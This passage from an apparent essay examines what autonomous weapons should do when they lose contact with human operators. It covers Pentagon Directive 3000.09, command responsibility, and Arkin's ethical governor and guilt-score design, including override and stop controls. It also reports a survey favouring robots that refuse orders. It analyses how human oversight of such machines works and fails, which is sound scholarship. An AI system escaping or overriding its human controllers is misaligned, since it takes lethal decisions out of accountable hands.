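Under mission command, Nelson gave his captains the purpose and let them choose the action. A prime minister whose letter orders retaliation delegates almost the opposite, having already chosen the action and left the captain to judge only whether the conditions for it have been met. If the letter instead tells the captain to use his own judgement, he has to decide whether to kill perhaps millions of people, on the authority of someone who is probably dead.

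The letters come close to satisfying the standing argument, because an elected leader makes the decision in advance. But they leave little prospect of review, since the prime minister won't be there to answer for the order and there may be no court or parliament to question the captain. The letters are therefore a precedent for setting rules beforehand, but not for combining rules with review.

### Directive 3000.09

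Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, used to deal directly with lost links. The 2012 version required that if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles must "not autonomously select and engage individual targets" that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only what an operator has picked. A drone that had lost its link could still attack the tank its operator had chosen, but it couldn't select another target itself.

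The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that version, omits the clause. It requires weapons to complete their attacks within a period and an area that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon that is out of contact can't obtain input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits. Within them, an approved autonomous weapon may keep choosing and attacking targets while the link is down.

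The Pentagon used to forbid semi-autonomous weapons from choosing their own targets when they lost contact. Dropping that clause probably had a limited effect, because a weapon that did this would have an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Its definitions distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons quite strictly. An operator selects a target by picking out a particular flotilla, but not by naming a model of ship. By that standard, a drone that looks for propane tanks in general is autonomous.

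The main exemption from senior review is for autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack, as long as an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the exemption now extends to supervised weapons defending uncrewed vessels. His examples of objects include aircraft and vehicles, so a boat would presumably count as one even with four fishermen in it.

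A weapon counts as supervised if its design lets operators stop it. A navy could therefore classify the escort ship as supervised, skip the review, and lose its link to the ship a week later. Skipping the review would be hard to defend if the navy had expected the link to fail, because the exemption depends on how it intended to use the ship.

Scharre writes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space, but the directive sets no maximum number of days or miles, so a limit could be as loose as three months in an entire ocean. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive also leaves its central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", undefined. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It isn't clear how often officials have held such a review. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson's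 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed one.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often say it does.

The 2023 version still seems to be in force in December 2026. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, showed no change to it as of August, and no replacement appears to have followed. Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous weapons to begin operating by October 2027.

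Congress may impose stricter rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that a Senate committee completed in June. The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision and some way for people to intervene or take manual control. A machine that is out of contact could hardly meet this requirement, unless being open to supervision when the link works is enough.

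### Ukraine's policy and ship defences

Ukraine's official policy, under which a human picks every target, is stricter than the American one. It is close to the 2012 American clause, because a drone that loses its link may finish its attack on the chosen target but doesn't put anyone else at risk. The test near Chasiv Yar that Kokhanovskyy described would not fit the policy.

Navies have allowed machines much more freedom against missiles. Once a sailor switches the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, to automatic, it can find, track and fire at an incoming missile without further orders. *Warfare* (2026), a short overview of autonomous weapons, observes that people can in principle control such systems but react far too slowly to keep up with them. Even a crew standing next to the gun is therefore, in one sense, out of contact with it. Few people object to this, probably because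 a missile carries no one and is almost always an attack.

### What the machine should do when the link fails

When a machine loses its link, it can hold fire or keep acting within limits people set beforehand. While holding fire, the escort ship can still warn the boat or block its path.

The case for holding fire is strongest when a short delay would do little harm and the link is likely to return. But an enemy can cut the link on purpose. If the escort ship held fire whenever it lost contact, anyone with a jammer could stop it from fighting and then attack the supply ship.

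It is safer if losing contact can narrow what a machine is allowed to do but never widen it. Giving the machine more freedom because nobody is left to ask is dangerous, since anyone who dislikes the restrictions would then have a reason to let the link fail. According to a famous story, Nelson put his telescope to his blind eye at Copenhagen in 1801 so that he wouldn't see a signal to break off the battle. People tell the story fondly because he won. The letters of last resort are an exception to the rule, but a submarine captain has to find other evidence that his government is gone before he opens one.

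Whether a machine should hold fire or act within limits depends partly on the target. Shooting at a missile by mistake usually wastes ammunition, while shooting at a person by mistake kills someone who may have been trying to surrender. The fast boat falls between the two because it is an object that may carry innocent people.

Where the ship serves also matters. Suppose the escort ship could serve either in a strait that both sides have closed to civilians, where 95% of approaching fast boats are attackers, or on a fishing ground, where only 10% are. The earlier figures of 10 sailors and 4 fishermen still apply.

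| Deaths per 100 boats | Closed strait | Fishing ground |
|---|---|---|
| The machine holds fire | 950 sailors | 100 sailors |
| The machine fires | 20 fishermen | 360 fishermen |

A well-calibrated machine would account for the difference by itself, but a badly calibrated one might report a 60% chance of attack in both places. An order to fire only in the closed strait would prevent most of the harm from that error, because the order is based on the admiral's knowledge of the traffic and not on the machine's estimate.

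The longer a machine is out of contact, the more likely its orders are out of date. If a war has a 1% chance of ending each day, a machine that has been out of contact for three days has about a 3% chance of fighting a war that is already over. After ninety days, the chance is about 60%.

This has happened to people. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944 with orders to fight on and never surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks and stayed in the jungle until 1974, when his former commander flew out to relieve him of duty. By then he and his companions had killed about thirty islanders. He was loyal and resourceful, and he understood his commander's intent, but his orders had no expiry date and he had no source of news he trusted.

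So the case for acting within preset limits is good for a gun set to shoot at missiles over a closed strait for the next three days, but poor for a drone that targets people near a town with no time limit. The escort ship could resemble either case, depending on its orders.

### Finding out afterwards

The laws of war already require some review. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and bring them before a court. The 1977 Additional Protocol obliges commanders to report violations by their troops and, where appropriate, to punish them. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own directive on the law of war requires its forces to report and investigate incidents when credible information points to a possible violation.

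These duties are too narrow to replace confirmation. If the machine reasonably took the fishermen for attackers, its shot may not have broken any law, so nobody would have to investigate it. The duty also arises only if someone suspects a violation, and if everyone aboard a boat dies, none of them can report one. Suppose the ship sinks 100 boats, 40 of them harmless, and the navy hears about only 5 of those 40. An admiral who relies on complaints will think the machine is wrong 5% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. To avoid this error, reviewers would have to examine every lethal decision that a machine makes out of contact, or at least a random sample.

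A Department of Defense instruction on civilian harm came closer to this. It applies to all operations that are conducted under rules of engagement and can harm civilians, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. But Rose and Allam reported that the US military has since gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, and the instruction will do little if nobody has the staff or the will to follow it.

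Reviewers also need records. To judge the escort ship's shot on the evidence, they would need the radar and camera data the machine had when it fired, and the limits then in force. They would want to know its estimate for this boat and how often its earlier estimates had proved right. A film of the sinking wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show what the machine had worked out beforehand.

The Pentagon's directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't list what a weapon must record about each strike. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate draft would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a central store of information on failures and near misses. Records of near misses could be especially useful, because reviewers could use them to find a fault before it killed anyone.

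### The commander who couldn't reach his troops

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander of crimes that his subordinates committed. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that he had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Courts have disagreed about whether commanders who were far away or out of contact are responsible for their troops' crimes. Japanese troops massacred civilians in Manila in February 1945, while their commander in the Philippines, Tomoyuki Yamashita, was in the mountains to the north. An American military commission sentenced him to death. In his dissent at the US Supreme Court, Justice Frank Murphy pointed out that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and were now punishing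 him for losing control. Yamashita was hanged in 1946.

In 2018, by contrast, the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose men had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that the trial court had paid too little attention to how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in another country.

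Murphy's objection seems fair in Yamashita's case, but it would be a weaker defense for an admiral who sent out a machine knowing that he would lose contact with it. He chose to rely on it anyway, and he could have shortened its mission or narrowed its orders.

The doctrine also fits machines badly, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine presumably doesn't have, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander over his own decision to use the weapon. *Warfare* suggests that whoever activates a weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but concedes that unpredictable machines are a problem for this view.

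Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, answer this with the law of negligence, under which the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. Even if an admiral had no idea that the machine would mistake a fishing boat's lamp for a weapon, he could certainly foresee that it might kill fishermen by mistake. This is a good reason to make the navy pay compensation, but a criminal conviction would usually require proof of something worse than carelessness.

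### Miller's proposal

Command responsibility may leave nobody to blame if everyone took reasonable care, and the responsibility gap would then remain. Miller (2025), a philosopher who works on institutions, thinks there need be no such gap in moral responsibility. In his view, politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon are responsible for the unjust harm it does if they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller calls this collective responsibility, meaning that individuals hold it jointly.

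When fifty people share responsibility, each of them may feel that they have none. Miller therefore wants institutions to create roles and weapons that let the people in charge use their moral judgement responsibly. For the escort ship, a named engineer might answer for its calibration, an intelligence officer for the information about local traffic, and the admiral for the limits. If the machine sank a fishing boat because the traffic data were three months old, the reviewers would know whom to question first. They should still ask why the admiral relied on old data, since dividing the work shouldn't allow him to ignore what the others do.

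Miller would prohibit weapons that no human can supervise, and would allow supervised ones only under strict conditions. He doesn't conclude that shared responsibility makes it acceptable to leave a machine on its own. He argues that only humans can follow a moral principle because it is a moral principle, so a human has to remain in control. He accepts that control comes in degrees, and that a weapon might be acceptable if it carried a small charge over a short distance, could not change its own behaviour during the mission, and was used in trench warfare in an area that civilians had long since fled.

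Miller's position counts against the escort ship, because nobody can supervise a weapon that has lost its link, and his prohibition would seem to require such a weapon to hold fire. A supporter of rules and review can use his account of who is responsible but has to reject the prohibition. One reason to reject it is that his conditions concern place, time and target. If those conditions are strict enough to make a weapon acceptable when its supervisor has two seconds to react, it isn't obvious that losing the supervisor makes the weapon unacceptable.

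### The case nobody foresaw

The people who write a machine's instructions can't foresee everything, and the decisions that matter most may be the ones they didn't foresee. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and locked on to the chaff. It fired, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. Both the gun and the chaff worked more or less as designed, but the gun's instructions made no allowance for a friendly ship behind the cloud.

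One remedy is to order the machine to hold fire in any situation its orders don't cover. This helps only if it can recognise such situations. The Phalanx could not have applied the order, because the chaff looked on radar like the kind of target it was supposed to shoot.

Miller thinks engineers can give a machine only non-moral substitutes for moral concepts such as innocence, because those concepts don't reduce to physical ones. He imagines a weapon instructed to shoot only at armed bipeds that wear light blue uniforms and are not close to other bipeds. A soldier who walks out alone to surrender with his rifle still on his back would meet this description. Miller doubts that anyone will find substitutes that reliably match the moral facts.

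He may be right about this, but it doesn't follow from the claim that moral concepts are irreducible. Whether a joke is funny probably doesn't reduce to facts about its wording either, yet a program might learn to predict fairly well which jokes will make people laugh. How well a substitute works depends on where the machine uses it. During a battle at sea, for example, "anything flying towards the ship at twice the speed of sound" is an excellent substitute for "a threat".

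Human subordinates also meet unforeseen cases, and mission command exists largely to help them handle those cases. The lieutenant at the bridge coped because he knew what the order was for. If a machine could use its commander's intent in the same way, the objection would be much weaker. For machines that can't, the objection is a good reason to keep the limits so narrow that surprises are rare, which may rule out most of the uses that armies want.

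### When nothing was recorded

Review may also never happen for lack of evidence. The two Ukrainian strikes left very little. A small attack drone destroys itself on impact, and if it has sent back no data, most of the evidence is lost.

The best response is to make recording a condition of the permission. A machine that could not preserve its records would then not be allowed to fire while out of contact, however good its judgement. This would rule out the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, at least as Kokhanovskyy described them. An army could meet the condition by sending a second drone to film the attack, or by storing the first one's data in a part that survives. Either would add cost and weight, which an army that is losing ground may think it can't accept.

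The condition must be that there was good reason, when the machine fired, to expect a review, whether or not one takes place. Suppose the escort ship fires with a working recorder aboard, under an admiral who examines every strike. The next day an enemy torpedo sinks the ship, and nobody will review the shot. It would be strange if the sinking made the shot wrong after the fact.

The expectation also has to be realistic. If the navy holds reviews but has never found fault with anyone, they won't make the admiral more careful about what his machine does. An army that examines its own strikes is not an impartial judge. The officer who would have confirmed the shot over the radio was no more impartial, but he could have stopped it.

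### Approving a shot after the fact

Suppose the navy reviews the shot afterwards and approves it. This approval might seem to supply the authority that was missing when the machine fired.

The law sometimes accepts approval given after an act in place of authorization before it. In 1840 a British naval officer, Joseph Denman, landed on the West African coast, freed the people held at a slave-trading station, and burned it down. He had no orders to destroy the buildings, but the government approved his actions when it learned of them. A Spanish slave trader named Burón sued him for the loss of his property. In 1848 the court held that the government's later approval was equivalent to a prior order, so Denman was not personally liable.

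The government's approval made the British state answerable for the raid instead of Denman, but it didn't affect whether he was right to burn the station. If he was right, it was because people were being held there for slave ships, which was already true before the government heard about the fire.

Some permissions have to come before the act. A patient who learns that a surgeon operated on him without asking can forgive the surgeon, but he can't consent afterwards. If he was unconscious and bleeding to death, the surgeon was justified because there was good reason to think he would have agreed. His thanks afterwards would show that the surgeon had guessed correctly, but the operation would have been just as justified if he had died during it.

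The same seems true of the escort ship. If its orders covered the boat and its evidence was good enough, reviewers can find that the shot was justified. If its orders did not cover the boat, the navy can accept liability and pay the fishermen's families, but it can't give the machine permission retroactively. If it could, an unjustified shot would become justified once a committee approved it, and would stay unjustified if the committee never met.

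## A machine designed to review its own strikes

A reviewer ashore may not see the escort ship's records for weeks, and the ship may meet many more boats in that time. If the ship sank a fishing boat on the first day, a system on board that detected the mistake could help prevent another. Around 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech designed software for this purpose. It would check each attack against rules beforehand, assess the damage afterwards, and disarm the machine if the damage exceeded the software's prediction by too much.

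Arkin, who thought that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, had a three-year grant of $300,000 from the US Army Research Office. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, this was far less than any of his earlier defence grants. The project began with an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin's final report to the Army, states that 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical, and 49% thought guilt would be useful in a military robot. The typical respondent was a young man with a positive attitude to robots, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

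The team then built prototypes and ran them in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. No real weapon was involved.

### The ethical governor

The software's first component, the ethical governor, acts before a strike. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* describes the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. In the paper's simulations, the rest of the software proposed attacking every enemy it recognised, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.

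The governor first turns evidence from sensors, maps and mission information into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where commanders have allowed attacks) or that it is near a hospital. One statement is that the machine has identified the target with enough certainty. If this is false, the machine may not fire, but it can move to get a better look.

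Prohibitions come next. They encode parts of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the governor blocks the attack if even one applies.

If nothing forbids the attack, the governor checks whether at least one of the machine's orders requires it to attack a target of this kind. Without such an order, it may not attack. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that this requirement makes it easier to say who is responsible for a killing, since somebody must have written the order and somebody must have accepted it.

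The last step is proportionality. The governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then compares the expected harm with the importance of the target, and the machine holds fire if every option would do too much harm. In one simulation, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb where it would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

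### The funeral

In another simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. It identifies them as the enemy, and its orders oblige it to attack them. But the software classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and one of the prohibitions forbids attacks near such places. The governor therefore blocks the attack at the second step, without checking obligations or proportionality, and reports the reason to the human commander. The team based the case on a September 2006 news story about the US military's decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

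The outcome seems humane, but the rule protected the cemetery, not the mourners. It would not have stopped the attack if the burial had been in an open field. It would also have protected soldiers setting up a mortar among the graves, because it had no exception for them.

The governor also depends on classifications that it doesn't make itself. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the machine has to classify people correctly before it can apply a rule about soldiers and civilians. Arkin and colleagues assumed that machines would one day identify targets accurately, but conceded that in most situations this was beyond the technology of the time.

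*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) states that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Arkin's prototype avoided the problem with a table that set how much damage was acceptable at each level of military importance, and a human assigned the level.

Suppose the escort ship had a governor of this kind, and the machine estimated a 60% chance that the fast boat was attacking. Whether that was enough would depend on a threshold somebody set before the ship sailed. The governor would apply the threshold reliably, but it could not show that the threshold was right.

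### Authorised, and responsibility assumed

All these steps run in a loop that continues only while the machine is authorised to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has assumed responsibility. If any of these conditions is missing, the machine can't attack, however good its evidence. Because the design presupposes a human authority, we can't learn from Arkin's software whether a machine that nobody had authorised could be justified in firing.

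It doesn't require a working radio, though. People can authorise the mission and accept responsibility before the machine leaves, and both conditions can still hold after the link fails. The governor, not a distant officer, then grants permission to fire at each target. This fits the view that rules set beforehand and review afterwards can replace confirmation. The published loop has no time limit, so a commander who wanted the authorisation to expire would have to add one.

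### The ethical adaptor

After each strike, the ethical adaptor uses the machine's own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other available intelligence to estimate the damage. It compares this estimate with the governor's prediction for civilian deaths, friendly deaths and damage to civilian buildings. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a score that the designers call guilt, though they don't suggest that the robot feels anything. Criticism from human operators can also raise the score.

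The score can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As it rises, the adaptor disables the machine's weapons class by class, starting with the most destructive. When the score reaches its maximum, the adaptor forbids all lethal force until people have reviewed the machine's conduct or an operator has overridden the ban. The machine can stay in the field for reconnaissance.

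The formula adapts a psychological model of human guilt by Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck:

Guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* measures how much guilt the situation calls for, and *θ* is a threshold for the particular robot, set at the start of the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. The adaptor finds *β* by multiplying each of four kinds of harm by a weight and adding the results. An operator can also add a constant.

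In the worked example, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It predicts no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, then bombs an enemy unit in the first zone. Ground forces later find that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged civilian building. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the threshold and the constant are evidently zero.

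| Harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt after multiplying by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |

The total is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, against a maximum of 100. The paper defines the third kind of harm as a number of casualties, but the calculation uses 1 instead of 2 because the prediction was wrong by "a single magnitude". If the adaptor had counted both deaths, the score would have been 95.25, and the first strike would almost have disarmed the helicopter.

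A score of 57.75 was above the limit for the bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. The helicopter flew on to the second kill zone and attacked another target with Hellfire missiles. Again, more civilians died than the helicopter had predicted. The score reached the maximum, and the adaptor shut down every weapon.

Arkin and colleagues don't say how many people died in the second strike or how much guilt it added. With the same weights, a prediction again wrong by one level, and no building damaged, it would have taken seven deaths for guilt to reach 100. If the prediction was wrong by two levels, the excess alone would have been enough.

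The adaptor did what its designers intended, but more civilians died before it disarmed the helicopter. Switching to a smaller weapon limits the harm from the next mistake without making that mistake less likely. The helicopter's prediction of the harm to people nearby had been wrong, and nothing had corrected how it made such predictions. With a maximum of 50, the helicopter would have stopped after the first strike. But a machine that disarms itself so easily could leave the people it is guarding without protection, and an enemy might learn to make it disarm by hiding civilians near targets.

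### What the score leaves out

The weights were arbitrary. The designers called them placeholders and suggested that simulations or a future learning method might supply better ones. It would therefore be unfair to criticize the design heavily for giving a friendly casualty infinite weight and a civilian casualty a weight of 1, though those are uncomfortable numbers to choose even for a demonstration. The design would have other problems whatever the weights were.

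The guilt score mostly reflects how unexpected the harm was. Of the 57.75 points, 56.25 came from harm beyond what the target's importance allowed, which the helicopter hadn't predicted, and only 1.5 came from the two deaths themselves. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* likewise describes the adaptor as a response to "unexpectedly high levels of battle damage". Suppose the machine predicts that a strike will kill 20 civilians, the target's importance allows this, and 20 civilians die. The comparison adds no guilt because the damage doesn't exceed the prediction. Even if the adaptor ran the formula anyway, it would add only 15 points.

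This is nearly the reverse of how we judge people. A driver who kills a child he couldn't have seen may feel terrible, but we blame the driver who saw the child and kept going. The adaptor would give the first driver a high score and might give the second none.

Arkin could reply that the governor is meant to block any wrong the machine predicts, and the adaptor to deal with the rest. This division of labour is sensible as long as the governor's rules are right. But if a commander has rated the target too highly, the governor will permit the 20 deaths, the adaptor will detect no error, and the same will happen at the next target.

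The score can also disarm a machine whose judgement is good. Suppose the escort ship fires at every boat it rates as 60% likely to be attacking, and predicts no civilian deaths because it classifies each boat as an attacker. Every time it kills 4 fishermen, its score rises by 0.75 × (4 + 50), or 40.5 points, so the third such mistake disarms it. If the machine is well calibrated, 40% of the boats are harmless, and on average it will make its third mistake after seven or eight boats. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin called such cases "moral luck", meaning that an action can inadvertently turn out to be unethical. Disarming a machine after several bad surprises is still prudent, but the adaptor doesn't count the strikes that went as predicted, so it can't distinguish a machine that is often wrong from one that has fired many times.

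Military importance also lowers the score. The prototype set *a* at 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, which gives these results for the same bombing:

| Importance of the mission | Guilt from the strike | Identical strikes needed to disarm the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 38.5 | 3 |

The formula counts a mission's importance twice, first to determine how many civilian deaths are excessive and then to discount those excessive deaths. There may still be a good reason to keep a machine armed for longer on a vital mission.

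The most serious problem for a machine that is out of contact is getting the evidence its self-review needs. In the example, the helicopter detected the damaged building itself, but ground forces discovered the two deaths. Without their report, the score would have been 18.75, for the building alone. The escort ship has no ground forces. If it sinks a fishing boat and everyone aboard drowns, it may detect nothing that contradicts its classification of the boat as an attacker, and its guilt score will stay at zero. The self-review is therefore likely to work worst when the link is down, even though the ship needs it most then.

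The adaptor also doesn't determine why a strike went wrong. It imposes a consequence when the outcome is bad, without examining whether the decision itself was bad. The cause might be a stray bomb, an outdated map or a mistake about who was in the building, and each calls for a different remedy. The design included a later stage in which reflection on such causes could lead to new prohibitions, but the team had not built it when they wrote the paper.

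### The responsibility advisor

Before sending the machine out, an operator uses a third component, the responsibility advisor. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, then picks a mission that a commander has approved. The advisor displays each order that could require the machine to kill, along with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept the orders one by one. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

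Arkin and colleagues offered this as a reply to Sparrow's argument about responsibility. Like Champagne and Tonkens' volunteer, the operator gives the families of the dead someone to question but may not deserve blame. An operator who clicks through a dozen screens before a mission may not have understood them.

In the team's modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played a new user and checked that the right information appeared. One scenario was the cemetery, and the other came from video footage in which an Apache helicopter shot three insurgents, killing two, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both cases, so the screens worked, but the team was still studying whether people who read them would obey the laws of war more often.

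The advisor also manages overrides, which let people reverse the governor's decision while the machine is in the field. An operator can stop an attack at once, without giving reasons. To make the machine fire when the governor has forbidden it, two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must each send a coded authorisation, and neither message may come from the weapon. The operator must also read and tick off an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues didn't recommend using the override to fire, and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the machine could err only by not firing.

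The unequal treatment seems right, but the underlying logic is a little risky because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor withdraws its own permission because a civilian has come into view. If the design is taken literally, the override would now turn the permission back on, with only the requirement for a second person to prevent it. Separate controls for "stop" and "fire" would avoid this.

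When the machine is out of contact, nobody can use either override. Losing the power to force an attack matters little and may even help, but losing the stop button is more serious, because only the governor's rules and the guilt score can then restrain a machine that has started making mistakes. A machine that has disarmed itself will also stay disarmed, since no operator can restore its weapons. This is safer for the fishermen, but not for the crew of the supply ship.

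### What happened to the idea

The project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng that the system "was not intended to be fielded", but that he hoped others might use its core ideas. He wanted such machines only for narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings or finding snipers, in wars between states, and not for counter-insurgency. Earlier he had told Communications of the ACM that researchers in his position hand in their work and get little or no feedback. There seems to be no public record of an armed force fielding a weapon that keeps a guilt score, though armies don't publish everything.

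Arkin's group also applied the design to health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that a caregiver misses the usual signs of emotion and the relationship suffers. The group gave a robot a version of the governor that used rules from occupational therapy instead of the laws of war. The robot would step in if, for instance, the patient and caregiver began to shout at each other. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the basic architecture was the same. The adaptor's successor modelled shame, embarrassment and empathy as well as guilt. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes another civilian project, which looked at how a robot could reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions.

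Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) used formal methods to prove how a robot with a component called an "ethical consequence engine" would behave. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) addresses arbitrary weights by proposing that an autonomous system could run many simulated scenarios, derive the weights from them automatically, and then decide whether to fire. A designer would not have to pick the weights by hand, but someone would still have to explain why weights derived from simulations should determine how much a civilian's life counts.

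DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called ASIMOV that looks for ways to score how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts and stressed that the programme was not building weapons or designing algorithms for them. At the time, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The New Republic reports that the agency allotted the programme $5 million in its 2024 budget request, more than sixteen times Arkin's grant, with $22 million to follow in 2025. DARPA also funded *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark of whether autonomous systems are ethically ready for use.

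## Whether an agent's check on itself counts as evidence

A guilt score like Arkin's is of little use to the escort ship if nobody can tell it that a strike went wrong. But the ship can check its reasoning before it fires, and reaching the same answer twice may seem to give it better grounds for firing than reaching it once.

### The second newspaper

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who justifies a translation by looking the word up in a dictionary that exists only in his imagination. An objector replies that we often check one memory against another, as when a man who isn't sure when his train leaves calls to mind the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein answers that this works only because the man could test his memory of the page against a real timetable. The imaginary dictionary allows no such test, so Wittgenstein compares consulting it to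 buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

If a figure is smudged in one copy of a newspaper, a second copy will probably show it clearly, but if the reporter got the story wrong, every copy will contain the same mistake. Asking a language model the same question twice is useful in a similarly limited way. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a different answer would suggest that the first was a fluke, but a matching answer could repeat the same mistake.

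*Private language argument*, an encyclopedia article, explains that Wittgenstein thought it makes no sense to call an answer correct if nothing independent could settle whether it is, and that he wasn't casting doubt on memory. In the escort ship's case, the machine's answer can still be correct, because the boat is either attacking or not, whatever the machine calculates. But repeating the calculation provides no new evidence that the answer is correct.

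### A source that vouches for itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could justify the claim that a source of belief, such as eyesight or memory, is reliable. The simplest method, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, is to sample beliefs from the source and count how many are true. But to check whether we saw a boat correctly, we have to look again or listen to someone else who looked, both of which rely on the senses. We can't show that the source is reliable without using it, a problem called epistemic circularity.

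Suppose the escort ship's machine reviews its last fifty classifications by running the recordings through the same software, and the review marks all fifty correct. It would have done the same if thirty of the boats classified as attackers had been fishing boats, so the perfect score is no evidence that the classifications were accurate.

Alston nevertheless thought people could be justified in trusting their senses without first showing that their senses are reliable. On his view, someone whose eyesight is in fact good could then use its track record to justify the belief that it is good. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting such arguments has worse consequences than Alston thought. One problem here is that a machine with bad software could produce the same argument word for word.

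Alston began from the work of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Reid thought it arbitrary to trust reason while demanding proof that the senses are reliable, since both came from the same maker. This suggests a good reply on the machine's behalf. Every thinker has to rely on its own faculties at some point. An officer who double-checks his decision uses the same brain that made it, so if circularity disqualified the machine's check, it would disqualify his too.

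But the reply shows only that an agent may start by trusting itself. The machine's second look would count as evidence only if the agent should trust itself more each time it consulted itself, and Reid's argument gives no reason to think so. People's faculties also have a history that a new machine lacks. By the age of thirty, a man who was bad at judging distances would have had enough falls to reveal the problem.

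### The pilot short of oxygen

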